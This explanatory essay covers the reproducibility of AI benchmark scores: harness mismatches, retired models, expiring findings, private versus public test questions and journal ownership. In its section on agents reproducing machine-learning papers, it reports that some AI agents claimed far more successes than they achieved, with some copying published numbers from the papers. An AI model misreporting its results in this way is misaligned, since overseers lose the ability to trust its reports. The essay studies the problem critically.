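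The other three all involved Entity-Matching, a test in which a model decides whether two shop listings describe the same product. HELM and Batzner's team had each drawn 1,000 examples from the same data, using the same procedure and random seed. The two sets had the same identification numbers but no examples in common. A newer version of pandas, a widely used program for handling data, had put the rows in a different order, so the same draw picked different products. Someone comparing only the final scores would not have known that the tests were different.

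HELM recorded a score of zero for the model Pythia-6.9B on a reasoning benchmark because the software treated a line break as the end of an answer. Each of the model's answers began with a line break, so they were all recorded as empty. Batzner and colleagues ran the model with different software and got real answers that scored low but above zero, so the reproduction was more trustworthy here than the published result.

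On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, the old and new scores agreed for about 92% of the items. The disagreements look like ordinary randomness, because the recipe calls for varied answers. If a model has a chance p of getting an item right, two runs agree on it with probability p² + (1 − p)². That is 92% when p is 0.04 or 0.96, but 82% when p is 0.1 or 0.9, as in the example of 500 questions above. Two runs of that test would disagree on about 90 questions, although their total scores would probably differ by only a few points.

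Some smaller differences remained unexplained, mostly for Pythia. The three models are old and small, so the study can't show how often such problems affect current ones. But details are missing throughout the database, which covers more than 22,000 models. For 98% of the results, nobody recorded which service ran the model.

None of these mismatches suggests that a score was invented. But researchers chose models they could run, most of which have open weights, so the cases are not a random sample of release posts.

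### Repeated mistakes and retired models

A perfect match can be misleading too, because the second team may repeat the first team's mistake. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) tested this with known faults in the scoring of small models. One fault counted every unreadable answer as an "A", which gave the model credit whenever "A" was correct. It reports that in 9 of the 20 cases that could be judged, the fault substantially distorted the score and did so again on a retest. Seven of those nine results follow largely from how the experiment was built, so the proportion means little. The example still shows why an outsider should read some of the answers as well as repeat the calculation.

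A team may also be unable to reproduce a score because the model has been withdrawn. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) tested 15 models through an outside provider between 30 May and 11 June 2026. By 17 August, the provider had permanently withdrawn ten of them. Other people can still check the saved answers for scoring errors, but nobody can rerun the questions on those ten models through that provider.

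Anyone who keeps a copy of an open-weights model can still run it years later. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) recommends that researchers justify their choice of model and explain how they dealt with any threats to their conclusions. This is reasonable advice for studying language models in general, but it helps less when researchers are checking the score of a particular company's closed model, because they can't substitute an open one.

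### Scores copied from other reports

Developers often compare new models with rivals, but they don't always test the rivals themselves. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, drawn at random from 64 that met the study's criteria. In eight, the developers reran the rival models under a single setup. In 22, they copied some or all of the comparison scores from other reports. Eight reports included a third-party evaluation.

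Two AI models read and coded the reports, a third settled their disagreements, and a program checked that their quotations were real. No person has yet checked the coding. The first two models agreed well on these questions, so the counts are probably about right for this sample. The counts may make the industry as a whole look better than it is, because the sample left out models whose documentation doesn't link to a paper.

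When developers copy a rival's published score, it is hard to tell whether a lead comes from the model or the harness. Devstral Small 2 scored 68.0% in its developer's harness and 56.4% in the public one. A rival that scored 62% would appear to be behind Devstral or ahead of it, depending on which figure the rival's developer copied.

Rerunning every model under one setup is better, but it can still be unfair. The public leaderboard used one setup for every model and gave gpt-oss-120b less than half the score OpenAI had reported. A developer that tests every model in a harness designed around its own could lower its competitors' scores in the same way, even unintentionally. The most informative comparison would give each model's score in a common harness and in the best harness available for it. Developers who copy a score should at least say so. Türkoğlu cites the report on Mistral 7B as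 a good example because its developers reran all the comparison models and said so.

### New questions and old rankings

All the evidence so far concerns benchmarks' original questions. The best-known attempt to replicate a benchmark with new questions involves ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that computer-vision researchers had used to compare models for about a decade. They had tested so many models on the same images that they might have been choosing whatever happened to work on those images.

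In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar collected 10,000 new images, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and tested existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, far more than chance could explain, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. The better models lost slightly less accuracy than the others. If researchers had been tuning their models to the old images, the newest models should have lost the most.

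The new images were probably a little harder. In 2020, Engstrom and colleagues traced most of the drop to a subtle error the team had introduced when matching the new images to the old ones. The team had asked several people whether each image showed the right object and had used their answers to choose images as clear as the originals. With only a few answers per image, some unclear images looked clear by chance and got into the new set. Engstrom and colleagues estimated that this accounted for all but about 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop.

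Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book about benchmarks, concludes from results like these that researchers should treat the ranking of models as a benchmark's main scientific result and give much less weight to the exact accuracy. The accuracy depends on details of the test that nobody can fully recreate, he argues, but the ranking often stays the same when the models are tested again. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Hardt considers AI benchmarks "fundamentally broken" but fixable.

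ImageNet is an encouraging example, but an easier case than today's language models. Most of the models in that experiment had learned from the same training images and had the same simple task, so there were no disputes over the test harness. Developers of language models choose their own training data, and some prepare their models much more than others do for the kinds of questions in popular benchmarks. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proposes giving every model the same practice on a task before testing it. Outsiders can do this with open models, but usually not with the closed ones that lead the rankings.

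The harness can also change how models rank. On the public leaderboard, gpt-oss-120b trails Devstral Small 2 by 30 points. In Mavrin's harness, the smaller gpt-oss-20b scores 4 points more than Devstral does on the leaderboard. Hardt's argument therefore seems strongest when every model is tested under conditions that suit it and the gaps are large. Rankings are least reliable among a few leading models with almost the same score, and those rankings attract the most attention.

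### Time horizons on other tasks

METR's estimates are harder to replicate with new tasks, because someone has to find out how long each one takes a person. Others have nevertheless applied the method to hacking. Sean Peters, an independent researcher, used five sets of security tasks in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (2025) and found that the 50% time horizon had been doubling about every five months. In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of roughly eight months for cyber tasks. METR's original paper, which used mainly software tasks, gave a figure of seven months.

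These results support METR's broad claim that the length of tasks models can complete has been growing exponentially, but they give much less support to any particular horizon estimate. Peters estimated a horizon of about six minutes for the best models of mid-2025, when METR's estimate for o3 was about 110 minutes. The two studies used different tasks, harnesses and methods of estimating human times, any of which could have contributed to the gap. We therefore can't infer from a two-hour horizon on METR's tasks whether a model can do other kinds of work that take people two hours.

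The three doubling times also differ more than they seem to. Over two years, a horizon that doubles every five months grows about 28-fold, while one that doubles every eight months grows 8-fold. Readers can therefore be fairly confident about whether progress is fast, but not about what the horizon will be in two years.

### Findings that expire

Researchers also publish general findings about language models, such as that they invent references or do badly at arithmetic. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, tested 50 widely cited findings of this kind on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they ran the same setup on all the models and fitted a trend in the effect by release date. They then compared the trend's value on 30 September 2026 with the effect in the original paper.

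| Verdict | Number of findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Expired: a fifth of the original effect or less | 22 | 44% |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% |
| Persists | 8 | 16% |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% |

In 2023, for example, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited did not exist. Under Queen and Zou's rule, this finding expires once the trend in the rate of invented citations falls to about 11%. Recent models rarely invent citations when given the same prompts, though some still do. Most of the other expired findings concern failures that newer models largely avoid, such as miscounting letters or giving up a correct answer when a user objects.

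An expired finding may still have been correct for the model it tested. Walters and Wilder studied a product that ran on GPT-3.5, and results from a 2026 model can't show that they miscounted its citations. Developers also read such papers and try to fix the faults they describe, so an accurate finding may expire partly because developers acted on it. To check the original count, someone would have to run the same prompts on the same version of GPT-3.5, which becomes impossible once the provider retires that version.

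But some of the original effects were probably overestimates. Researchers are more likely to publish and cite a striking result, and a result is more likely to be striking if chance has exaggerated it. Such a result would shrink when measured again even if the models had not changed. Comparing old papers with new models can't separate this shrinkage from real improvement.

The findings that lasted tend to concern preferences and judgement more than ability. One of the three that grew stronger is that AI judges favour their own answers, which affects every benchmark that relies on such judges. Evaluators can't assume that the next generation of models will lose this bias, even though newer models have stopped making many arithmetic mistakes.

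Queen and Zou estimate that most of the findings had disappeared or weakened substantially within 15 months of publication. Many studies test models that are already old by the time the study appears. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) covers 1,845 publications that compare language models, 88% of them journal articles. The median model was 474 days old (almost 16 months) when the study appeared online. In 2026, 69% of the publications tested models at least a year old.

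Queen and Zou published their results directly on the web. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) argues that the results would probably have been out of date after months of peer review. This has some support from 2024 publication data, in which the median model was 226 days old in preprints and 504 days old in journal articles. Peer review may not explain the whole difference, because preprints and journal articles may come from different fields, and some journal authors may have started with older models. Still, readers of a journal article should check which models it covers before applying its conclusions to a current one.

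Unlike a general finding, a benchmark score applies to a named model on a specific date. A better model therefore doesn't make the score false, only less useful to people choosing a model today.

### AI agents as replicators

Rebuilding someone else's experiment is slow, and AI agents could do more of it. Kohler and colleagues have already used agents to reanalyse social-science papers. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave agents the harder job of reproducing machine learning experiments from 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers.

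For each paper, the researchers chose one result in advance and specified how closely an agent had to match it. They usually chose the experiment that needed the least computing but still supported the paper's main claim. One task was to show that a method for classifying satellite images reached 79.42% accuracy, within a set tolerance. Each agent received the paper, any materials its authors had released, and limited time on powerful processors. It had to install the software, fix whatever broke and run the experiment.

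The papers fall into three groups. For 34 of them, the authors had released the code, the data and the trained model. For 33, the agent had to train the model itself, and for the other 33 it had to write the code from the description in the paper. Four agents tried each paper once, and 73 of the 400 attempts reproduced the result. The best agent in each group succeeded on 41% of the papers when everything was available, 27% when it had to train the model and 15% when it had to write the code.

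Even 41% is low for papers whose authors had released everything. In 76 of the 400 runs, the agent ran the right experiment but got a result outside the tolerance. In 63, it rewrote the method without checking any part against the paper's numbers. In 46, it ran the wrong experiment. Agents sometimes measured the wrong released file, and stronger agents did so at least as often as weaker ones. For seven papers, though, the authors had added to the confusion by releasing files that gave a different setting from the paper.

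The agents mostly stopped too early, and a lack of computing power was not the main obstacle. The unsuccessful runs used 29% of their budget on average. On the most demanding papers, the agents used about 6% of the budget and succeeded once in 48 runs.

The agents both overreported and underreported their successes. Overall, they reported success in 128 runs, but only 73 runs were confirmed as successful. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 successes, but only 10 of its runs passed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest agent overall, reported 19, but 27 of its runs passed. Salunkhe and colleagues used another AI model, Claude Sonnet 5, to trace each number back to the run that produced it and reject any that an agent had copied from the paper. Human graders scored the same runs without seeing Claude's marks and mostly agreed with them. Anyone who uses agents to check benchmark scores will need a similar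 inspection, since an agent with access to the published score can repeat it.

These rates probably understate what agents can do now. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models as agents because of the cost, and each of the four agents had only one attempt per paper. Agents also do far better when someone has first confirmed that a paper's code works, and they have nearly mastered CORE-Bench, an earlier benchmark that uses only such papers. But some of the agents may have seen the released code in training, which would make their success rates too high.

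For now, an agent's success in reproducing a paper is much stronger evidence than its failure. If 90 of 100 papers are sound, and an agent reproduces 41% of the sound ones and none of the others, it will fail on about 53 sound papers and all 10 unsound ones. A failure raises the chance that a paper is unsound from 10% to only 16%. That is too weak to justify accusing researchers of error, but it can help a human reviewer decide where to look first.

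Salunkhe and colleagues did not have people attempt the same tasks on the same computers, so they can't tell how many of the 76 near misses were the agents' fault. Random variation, different hardware or a mistake in the original paper could also have caused them. They cite an earlier project in which a researcher reproduced 162 of 255 papers, or 64%, without using the authors' code. That is well above the agents' 15%, but the papers were different and the researcher put in much more effort.

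The agents cost about $12 a run, or $66 for each confirmed reproduction. At that price, a conference could usefully add to peer review by having agents try to reproduce every accepted paper with released code, and then asking people to examine the suspicious failures.

Such a system would be least useful for checking the scores in many release posts. To limit costs, Salunkhe and colleagues excluded papers that depend on a paid or closed service, which ruled out 15 of the papers they audited. An agent can pay for access to a commercial model and run public test questions on it, but it has to guess the harness if the developer hasn't described it. Mavrin could recover the missing tools because gpt-oss has open weights and its raw output is visible, which is rarely true of a closed model.

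An agent also can't search secret training data for test questions, or tell whether a company has changed a model without renaming it. If the test set is private, only someone who holds the questions can run the test again, and everyone else has to trust that person's result.

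## Open methods and secret test questions

Supporters of open science would rather not depend on that kind of trust. Applied to benchmarks, their argument goes like this:

1. A result that others can't check deserves less trust than one they can.
2. To check a benchmark result, people need the questions, the harness, the settings and the model's raw answers.
3. Evaluators should therefore publish all four.

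Other things being equal, a result that others can check deserves more trust. This is true even if hardly anyone checks it, because an evaluator who knows that outsiders can recount the answers has a good reason to count carefully. But a contaminated score can be misleading even if every recount confirms it, and a score on unseen questions may be a better measure of the model, even though readers can check less of it.

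The list of what people need is about right, and its small details can matter a lot. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis raised the time limit for marking answers on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, from 60 seconds to 300. Some correct code had been marked wrong because it ran too slowly for the old limit. A programmer who knew the limit might have suspected this problem, which nobody could have guessed from the scores.

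Artificial Analysis also runs GDP.pdf, a Surge AI test in which models answer questions about long professional documents. Both companies use the same 100 tasks, but Surge AI gives the model the original file and has Gemini 3.5 Flash mark the answers, while Artificial Analysis extracts the text itself and has GPT-5.6 Luna mark them. Artificial Analysis describes both setups, so readers can see why it warns that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

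Checking a result doesn't require the evaluator to publish everything now. Twenty vetted people could check it today, or everyone could check it in two years. Publishing test questions can also change what the test measures, because it may change the next model's answers.

### Reasons to withhold material

ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's federal department for innovation and industry, makes maximum transparency the default. It asks evaluators to explain, at a minimum, the test's purpose and method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the result (including its statistical uncertainty) and any conflicts of interest. It says evaluators may need to withhold datasets with dangerous content, findings that would help people attack a model, and test questions at risk of contamination.

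Contamination is a strong reason to withhold questions and answer keys, but hardly a reason to withhold the harness or the settings. It also affects only models trained after the questions are published, so publishing a test in December can't contaminate a model that finished training in October. But evaluators usually want to use the same questions on the next model too.

ISED's remedy is to publish part of a test and hold back the rest as a control. Suppose a model gets 60% on both halves of a test, and its developer then trains a new version on the public half. If the new version gets 90% on the public questions and 62% on the hidden ones, it is fairly clear that most of the gain came from training on the public questions. But a developer can also use the public questions to generate thousands of similar ones and train on those. The score on the hidden half might then rise to 75%, and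 an outsider would struggle to tell this from a general improvement. ISED therefore argues that withholding a small part of a test doesn't help much, and that evaluators have to hold back a large proportion. Evaluators have not yet settled how large that proportion should be.

Developers can also tune a model to a test without seeing its questions. If a developer knows that AA-Briefcase's AI judges give higher scores for professional presentation, it can train its model to produce documents with that quality. Open methods make this easier, so the objection applies to methods as well as questions. But hiding the method would be a poor remedy, because readers would no longer know what the score means. Some tuning is also harmless. A model that has practised office projects may score higher because it has become better at them, and the score is misleading only if the improvement doesn't carry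 over to real work.

Dangerous content is a better reason for lasting secrecy. To test whether a model can help someone make a weapon, evaluators may need detailed questions and answers about how to make one. Contaminated questions eventually become useless and can then be released safely, but these answers remain dangerous after the test is retired. ISED recommends sharing them only with carefully vetted recipients who need them. Everyone else should get a description of how the evaluators built and validated the dataset, general information about its contents, and possibly some invented examples.

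This leaves the public least able to check some of the most important scores, such as a low score on weapons knowledge that a developer cites as evidence that its model is safe to release. ISED deals with this by separating three audiences. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments and oversight organisations get more sensitive information, and the developer may get detailed findings so it can fix the model.

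If evaluators give a developer the exact prompts that broke its model's safeguards, the developer can train against those prompts, and retesting with them will then show little about the safeguards in general. Evaluators therefore need enough attacks to report some and keep others for the next test.

The remaining objection is commercial confidentiality. ISED accepts withholding details that could enable misuse, compromise safety or undermine the test's validity, but it doesn't mention the questions' commercial value to their owner. AA-Briefcase, for example, has 91 tasks set in long business projects, with thousands of source files written or collected for the purpose, and a competitor could copy a published version for free. That commercial value explains why a company would keep its test secret, and perhaps why the test exists at all, but it gives readers no reason to trust the score.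 An evaluator who withholds questions on commercial grounds ought to offer some other way of checking them.

Confidentiality is a weaker excuse for withholding methods once a developer has advertised a score. The developer may not want to reveal a harness that gives its model an advantage, but buyers who don't have that harness can't tell from the score how well the model would perform for them.

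Evaluators who use other people's tests also face a conflict between openness and secrecy. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an alliance of nine countries and the European Union, published its *Best Practice* on automated tests. It advises evaluators to read a benchmark's questions where possible before choosing it, and to consider the risk of contamination, which a benchmark's creators can reduce by keeping the questions, the answers or both private. An evaluator following both pieces of advice would look for a test whose questions it can read but developers can't, and would depend on the test's owner to share them.

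Other parts of the advice apply equally well to public and private tests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wants evaluators who adjust their prompts or marking rules during an evaluation to record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. It also recommends comparing automated marks with human ones on a representative sample of answers. An evaluator can publish how often the two agreed even if the test is completely secret.

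### Private tests at Artificial Analysis

Artificial Analysis has quickly increased the weight of private tests in its Intelligence Index. On 4 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled their weight to 40% in version 4.2, explaining that this "reduces the ability for labs to game evaluations". Later that month, version 4.3 added AutomationBench-AA, a test of 657 unpublished, routine office software tasks, which raised the weight to 45% according to the published weights. Version 5, announced on 27 October, raised it to 60% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The current version, 5.0.1, has the same weights.

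| Version | Introduced | Weight of private tests | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | June 2026 | 20% | |
| 4.2 | September 2026 | 40% | Added AA-Briefcase |
| 4.3 | September 2026 | 45% | Added AutomationBench-AA |
| 5.0 | October 2026 | 60% | Added FrontierCode 2.0 |
| 5.0.1 | November 2026 | 60% | No change in weights |

"Private" here can mean that the tasks are secret, as in AA-Briefcase, or that the solutions are. CritPt is a set of research-level physics problems, and Artificial Analysis counted the version in Index 4.2 as held out because its solutions were secret. Keeping only the solutions secret gives weaker protection, as the dispute over FrontierMath showed.

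Because 60% of the Index is private, errors in the hidden part can easily change the ranking. If faulty marking lowered one model's private scores by an average of 5 points, its overall score would fall by 3. When version 5 came out, the leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 3 points ahead of the third, GPT-6.1 Sol.

One result of the change looks at first like evidence that developers had been gaming the public tests. In version 4.3, the best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader, and in version 5 it was 12 points behind. If developers of open-weight models had tuned them to public tests, adding private ones would expose this. But the separate scores don't fit that explanation well. Artificial Analysis found the widest gaps on HLE-Diamond (68% to 37%) and Terminal-Bench-Science (63% to 34%), and anyone can download both of those tests. On the private FrontierCode 2.0, the gap was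 18 points. The open-weight field's best model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, even led all the others on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is also public. (Its developer had announced the release of its weights but not yet made it.)

The new version also had harder tests and different weights, so the change in the gap doesn't show the effect of secrecy alone. Terminal-Bench-Science was also new. Developers have had little time to train on a public test that has just come out, so for a few months it may protect against contamination almost as well as a private one.

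FrontierCode 2.0 shows two limits of keeping test questions secret. Cognition, which sells AI coding tools, owns the benchmark, so a company with an interest in how coding models perform can see questions that are hidden from the public. OpenAI's access to FrontierMath raised a similar concern. FrontierCode's 132 tasks also come from real open-source projects, so a model might find a project's own solution online. A program scans each attempt and scores it zero if the model looked up the solution.

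The secrecy of any private test of a closed model also depends partly on the developers it is supposed to keep out. The evaluator can't download the model, so it has to send the questions to a service that the developer or its partners run. AI judges expose more of the test. In AA-Briefcase, the judge receives the task instructions and a marking criterion along with the finished work, and the judges are models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Those companies may never look at the material, and their terms may forbid them to use it. With an open-weight model, an evaluator can avoid this dependence by running the model on its own computers.

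### Whether private tests last longer

Evaluators also hope that private questions will keep a test useful for longer. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study for the ICML conference, tested this idea on 60 text-based benchmarks, most of which major developers had used in their own reports. It examined which benchmarks had become saturated, meaning that they no longer separate the best models from each other.

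They measured saturation by comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the likely error in those scores. For a score s on a test of n questions, they estimated the standard error as

SE = √(s(1 − s)/√n)

Akhtar and colleagues calculated a saturation index from the gap between the highest and fifth-highest model scores on a benchmark. They divided the gap by its standard error, which combines the errors of the two scores, to get a ratio R. The index is e^(−R²), so it is 1 if the top five models have identical scores and approaches 0 as the scores spread out. They called saturation high when the index was 0.7 or more, which means a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors.

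By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated. Public and private tests had similar results, and the researchers rejected their hypothesis that public tests saturate faster. A benchmark's age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The share of saturated benchmarks rose from 42.9% among those less than two years old to 54.5% among those more than five years old, though this trend was not statistically significant by itself.

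The usual standard error formula divides by n, but Akhtar and colleagues divided by √n so that the size of the test would not dominate the result. A test with 400 questions therefore counts as if it had 20. Suppose the best model gets 90% on it and the fifth-best gets 85%. The standard error of the gap is 10.4 points, the ratio is 0.48 and the index is 0.79, so the test counts as saturated. With the usual formula, the standard error is 2.3 points and the index is 0.01. Most people would say such a test still distinguishes the top models to some extent.

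This choice applies to both public and private tests, so it probably affects the total of 29 more than the comparison between them. It also complicates the finding about size. A larger n reduces the standard error, which lowers the index for any given gap, so some of the apparent benefit of larger tests comes from the formula.

A more basic problem with the comparison of public and private tests is that almost all the benchmarks were public. The February 2026 preprint counted 52 public benchmarks and 8 private ones, while the ICML version counts 56 and 4. The conclusion stayed the same after half the private group was reclassified as public, but this is weak evidence for it, because with so few private tests the study could hardly have found a difference. If two of four private benchmarks are saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 7% to 93%. The data would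 look much the same whether secrecy prevented most saturation or none.

Akhtar and colleagues argue that secrecy alone does not prevent saturation once people know what kinds of questions a test contains. The research group behind the study, the EvalEval Coalition (2026), makes the same point in its conference slides under the heading "Myth Busting". This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't measure what developers knew about any test, and the researchers acknowledge that their analysis does not directly identify the cause.

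Even a large study of this kind would provide little evidence about contamination. A test can become saturated because models have really learned to do everything in it, which Akhtar and colleagues describe as real progress. Keeping the questions secret wouldn't prevent this. A contaminated test can also still separate the top models if some developers trained on it and others didn't. Evaluators keep questions secret mainly so that a high score reflects ability rather than earlier exposure to the questions, and a private test can serve that purpose well even if it saturates as quickly as a public one.

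A better study would compare the same models on public and private questions from the same source. If a benchmark's creators wrote 1,000 questions and published 500 chosen at random, models trained before publication should do about equally well on both halves. If later models do better on the public half, the difference is a direct estimate of how much publication raised their scores. Epoch AI came close to this when it compared results on the FrontierMath problems OpenAI had with results on the problems it didn't have, though both groups of problems were small.

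Akhtar and colleagues warn evaluators against relying on secrecy alone. Their suggestions include larger tests, regular updates and hidden sets of questions that change over time.

Their data also suggest that secrecy may hide a benchmark's faults. They found documented quality problems, such as wrong answers or contamination, in 40 of the 60 benchmarks. Those 40 were on average almost two years older than the rest, perhaps partly because people had had longer to examine them. A private test may go years without a documented fault simply because outsiders can't read it to look for one.

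### What each compromise lets outsiders verify

Evaluators don't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing only a score. Several arrangements fall in between, and evaluators can combine them.

| Arrangement | What an outsider can verify | What the outsider still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Public method, private questions | Whether the prompts, settings and scoring rule are reasonable | The questions, the answer key and the score |
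| Released sample of questions | The quality and difficulty of the sample, and how a model does on it | That the hidden questions are similar |
| Raw answers without the key | Empty answers, refusals and crashes | Which answers are correct |
| Questions retired, then published | The old answer key and, with saved answers, the old scores | The current questions |
| Test run by a trusted third party | The third party's rules and independence | The third party's competence and honesty |
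| Access for named auditors | The auditors' identity, terms and published findings | The auditors' judgement |

Evaluators should at least publish their methods, because doing so carries almost no risk of contamination. Outsiders can then find faults such as the SciCode time limit, but they can't find a wrong answer in a question they have never seen. When Artificial Analysis moved from version 5.0 to 5.0.1, it adopted the CritPt authors' improvements to the test's marking and marked every model again. The version history records the change, but an outsider can't tell how many answers the old program marked wrongly, or whether the new one still has faults.

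Outsiders also find it hard to check the selection of questions. Index 5 uses 40 of the 70 problems in the new version of CritPt, after dropping the 30 that seven leading models solved on all five attempts. If three of the 70 had wrong official answers, all three would almost certainly be among the 40 kept, and the faulty share would rise from about 4% to 7.5%. The authors have revised the problems, so there may well be no wrong answers, but only people with access to the problems can check.

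Artificial Analysis publishes a sample of AA-Omniscience, its test of how much models know and how often they make things up, which lets outsiders read some of the questions. When it revised the test in October 2026, it removed the 600 questions it had already published and those that had become too easy, and corrected ambiguous or wrong ones. It then released a new sample, chosen so that models' accuracy and rate of invented answers would be consistent between the public and private sets.

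An outsider can test a model on such a sample and compare the result with the company's score for that model on the private questions. With 600 public questions, 3,000 private ones and a score near 50%, chance alone could produce a gap of about 4.4 points. A larger gap needs another explanation. For example, if a new model does much better on the sample than on the private questions, its developer may have trained on the sample. Agreement between the two scores is less informative for the models that Artificial Analysis used to choose the sample, because it selected questions that would make those models' scores agree.

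A sample of the questions is weaker evidence about whether the answer key is correct. Evaluators tend to check questions more carefully before publishing them, so the hidden ones may contain more mistakes. Outsiders could rely on the sample more if the evaluator drew it at random and left the mistakes in, though few companies would want to publish their mistakes.

The blog post *Every Benchmark is Broken*, by jonathanpgabor, argues that conferences should require sample data and encourage reviewers to examine it. It also argues that anyone should be able to report a faulty question, as people report bugs in open-source software. The writer concedes that this approach works against private benchmarks. NeurIPS already requires more than a sample, since it lets authors keep a test set private only if the public part of the data is their main contribution.

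Publishing a model's raw answers without the answer key helps outsiders find technical failures. HELM recorded a zero for Pythia-6.9B because the software had wrongly treated answers as empty, and a page of blank answers would have made any reader suspicious. But outsiders can't recalculate a score without knowing which answers are correct, though they can work out some of them if the questions are public. If the questions are private, publishing long answers can reveal the questions, because models often restate a problem before solving it. Publishing only the final answers, or the number of blanks and refusals, reduces that risk.

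Publishing questions after retiring them lets everyone check the answer key, but only after a delay. If the delay is two years, corrections may come when nobody uses the ranking any more. The evaluator should also save and publish the models' answers, since developers will have withdrawn some of the models by then. To prove that nobody has altered the questions in the meantime, the evaluator can publish a cryptographic hash of the file on the day of the test. The hash is a short code that changes if anyone changes the file, and outsiders can calculate it again when the questions come out. Delayed publication doesn't suit dangerous material, which has to stay secret even after the test.

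A trusted third party can keep the questions from developers and run the test itself. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has long done this in its Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. Developers submit working software, and NIST runs it on its own computers with photographs that the developers have never seen. This keeps both the developers' source code and NIST's photographs secret.

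This would be harder to arrange for the leading language models. A developer would have to hand over the weights, which are among its most valuable secrets, or let the third party send its questions to the developer's service. ISED still considers impartial third parties well suited to holding private questions, and names the members of the international network as candidates. A government institute doesn't need to sell reports to the companies it tests, although it may face political pressure. The public would still have to trust the institute, so it should publish its method and let someone else inspect its questions.

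The owner of a secret test can let a few named auditors read the questions under a confidentiality agreement and publish what they find without revealing the content. Unlike readers of a released sample, auditors can choose which questions to examine, so the owner can't clean those up in advance. They don't need to read many. If 10% of the questions in a large private test have wrong answers, the chance of finding no mistakes in 50 randomly chosen questions is 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.5%.

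The agreement has to guarantee that auditors can publish an unfavourable finding, and the auditors need to know the subject well enough to recognise a wrong answer. A useful report could be one sentence saying that 4 of 50 randomly chosen questions had the wrong official answer. Readers could work out that the share of wrong answers in the whole test is probably between 3% and 19%, and the other questions would remain secret.

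## Who owns journals, who reviews for them and who pays to read

Somebody has to pay auditors for the time they spend reading secret test questions. Journals have long relied on experts to review other people's work mostly for free, while the largest publishers earn billions of dollars in profit, which critics call exploitation. A journal that treats its reviewers unfairly or charges too much can still publish sound articles, so neither complaint counts against the reliability of research without separate evidence.

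### One article's path through a journal

Suppose a biologist at a public university studies an enzyme. A government grant pays for the materials, and the university pays the biologist's salary. The biologist writes up the result and submits it to one journal, because journals generally forbid submitting a manuscript to several at once. An editor decides whether to send it out for review. Editors are usually academics who do the job for little or no pay, though a few journals, including *Nature*, employ full-time editors. Two or more reviewers then assess the manuscript, usually without payment from the publisher.

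If the editor accepts the article, the publisher edits the text, lays out the pages, registers the article with databases and keeps it online. At a subscription journal, the biologist typically gives the publisher the copyright or an exclusive licence, and libraries pay for access, often through a bundle of journals called a "Big Deal". At an open-access journal, the biologist usually keeps the copyright and anyone can read the article for free, but the biologist's university or funder often pays an article processing charge. Hybrid journals sell subscriptions and also charge authors who want their articles to be free to read.

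Public money can pay for the research, the reviewers' time and the right to read the result. One academic interviewed for *Big Deal cancellations and scholarly publishing* (2026) said, "Society pays four times for our work." All the professors and graduate students in that study considered the system absurd.

Publishers also make money from data. *How Publishers Extract Money, Labor, and Data from Universities* (van der Kolk, 2026) notes that Elsevier's parent company owns tools that academics use to search for articles, share drafts and track citations. Informa, which owns Taylor & Francis, charged Microsoft about $10 million a year to use its data for AI training.

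### Private equity and other owners

Private-equity firms buy companies with investors' money, usually to sell them at a profit some years later. Springer has had several such owners. Two British firms, Cinven and Candover, bought Kluwer Academic Publishers and BertelsmannSpringer in 2003 and merged them into Springer Science+Business Media. In 2009 they agreed to sell it to EQT, a Swedish firm, and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. In 2013 BC Partners, another private-equity firm, offered €3.3 billion for the company. GlobalCapital's *Springer Science opts for LBO over IPO* describes this sale, which took the place of an expected stock-market listing.

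Springer merged with most of Macmillan's science and education business, including *Nature*, in 2015. The German media group Holtzbrinck, which had owned that business, and BC Partners became partners in the new company, Springer Nature. BC Partners extended its investment through a new fund in 2021. In the firm's announcement, Nikos Stathopoulos, a partner there, called Springer Nature a "highly defensive and market leading business". "Defensive" means roughly that its income should hold up in bad times. Open Library of Humanities' *Infrastructure Landlords* (2026) recommends reading what publishers tell investors to learn where they expect to have power over prices, while remembering that companies play up their strengths.

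Springer Nature joined the Frankfurt stock exchange on 4 October 2024 at €22.50 a share. It raised €200 million from new shares, and BC Partners sold some of its own, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises BC Partners on IPO of Springer Nature* (2024). BC Partners kept joint control with Holtzbrinck even as a minority shareholder. A separate company, the general partner, manages the business, and BC Partners' funds and Holtzbrinck controlled that company by pooling their votes, according to Springer Nature's *Combined group management report*.

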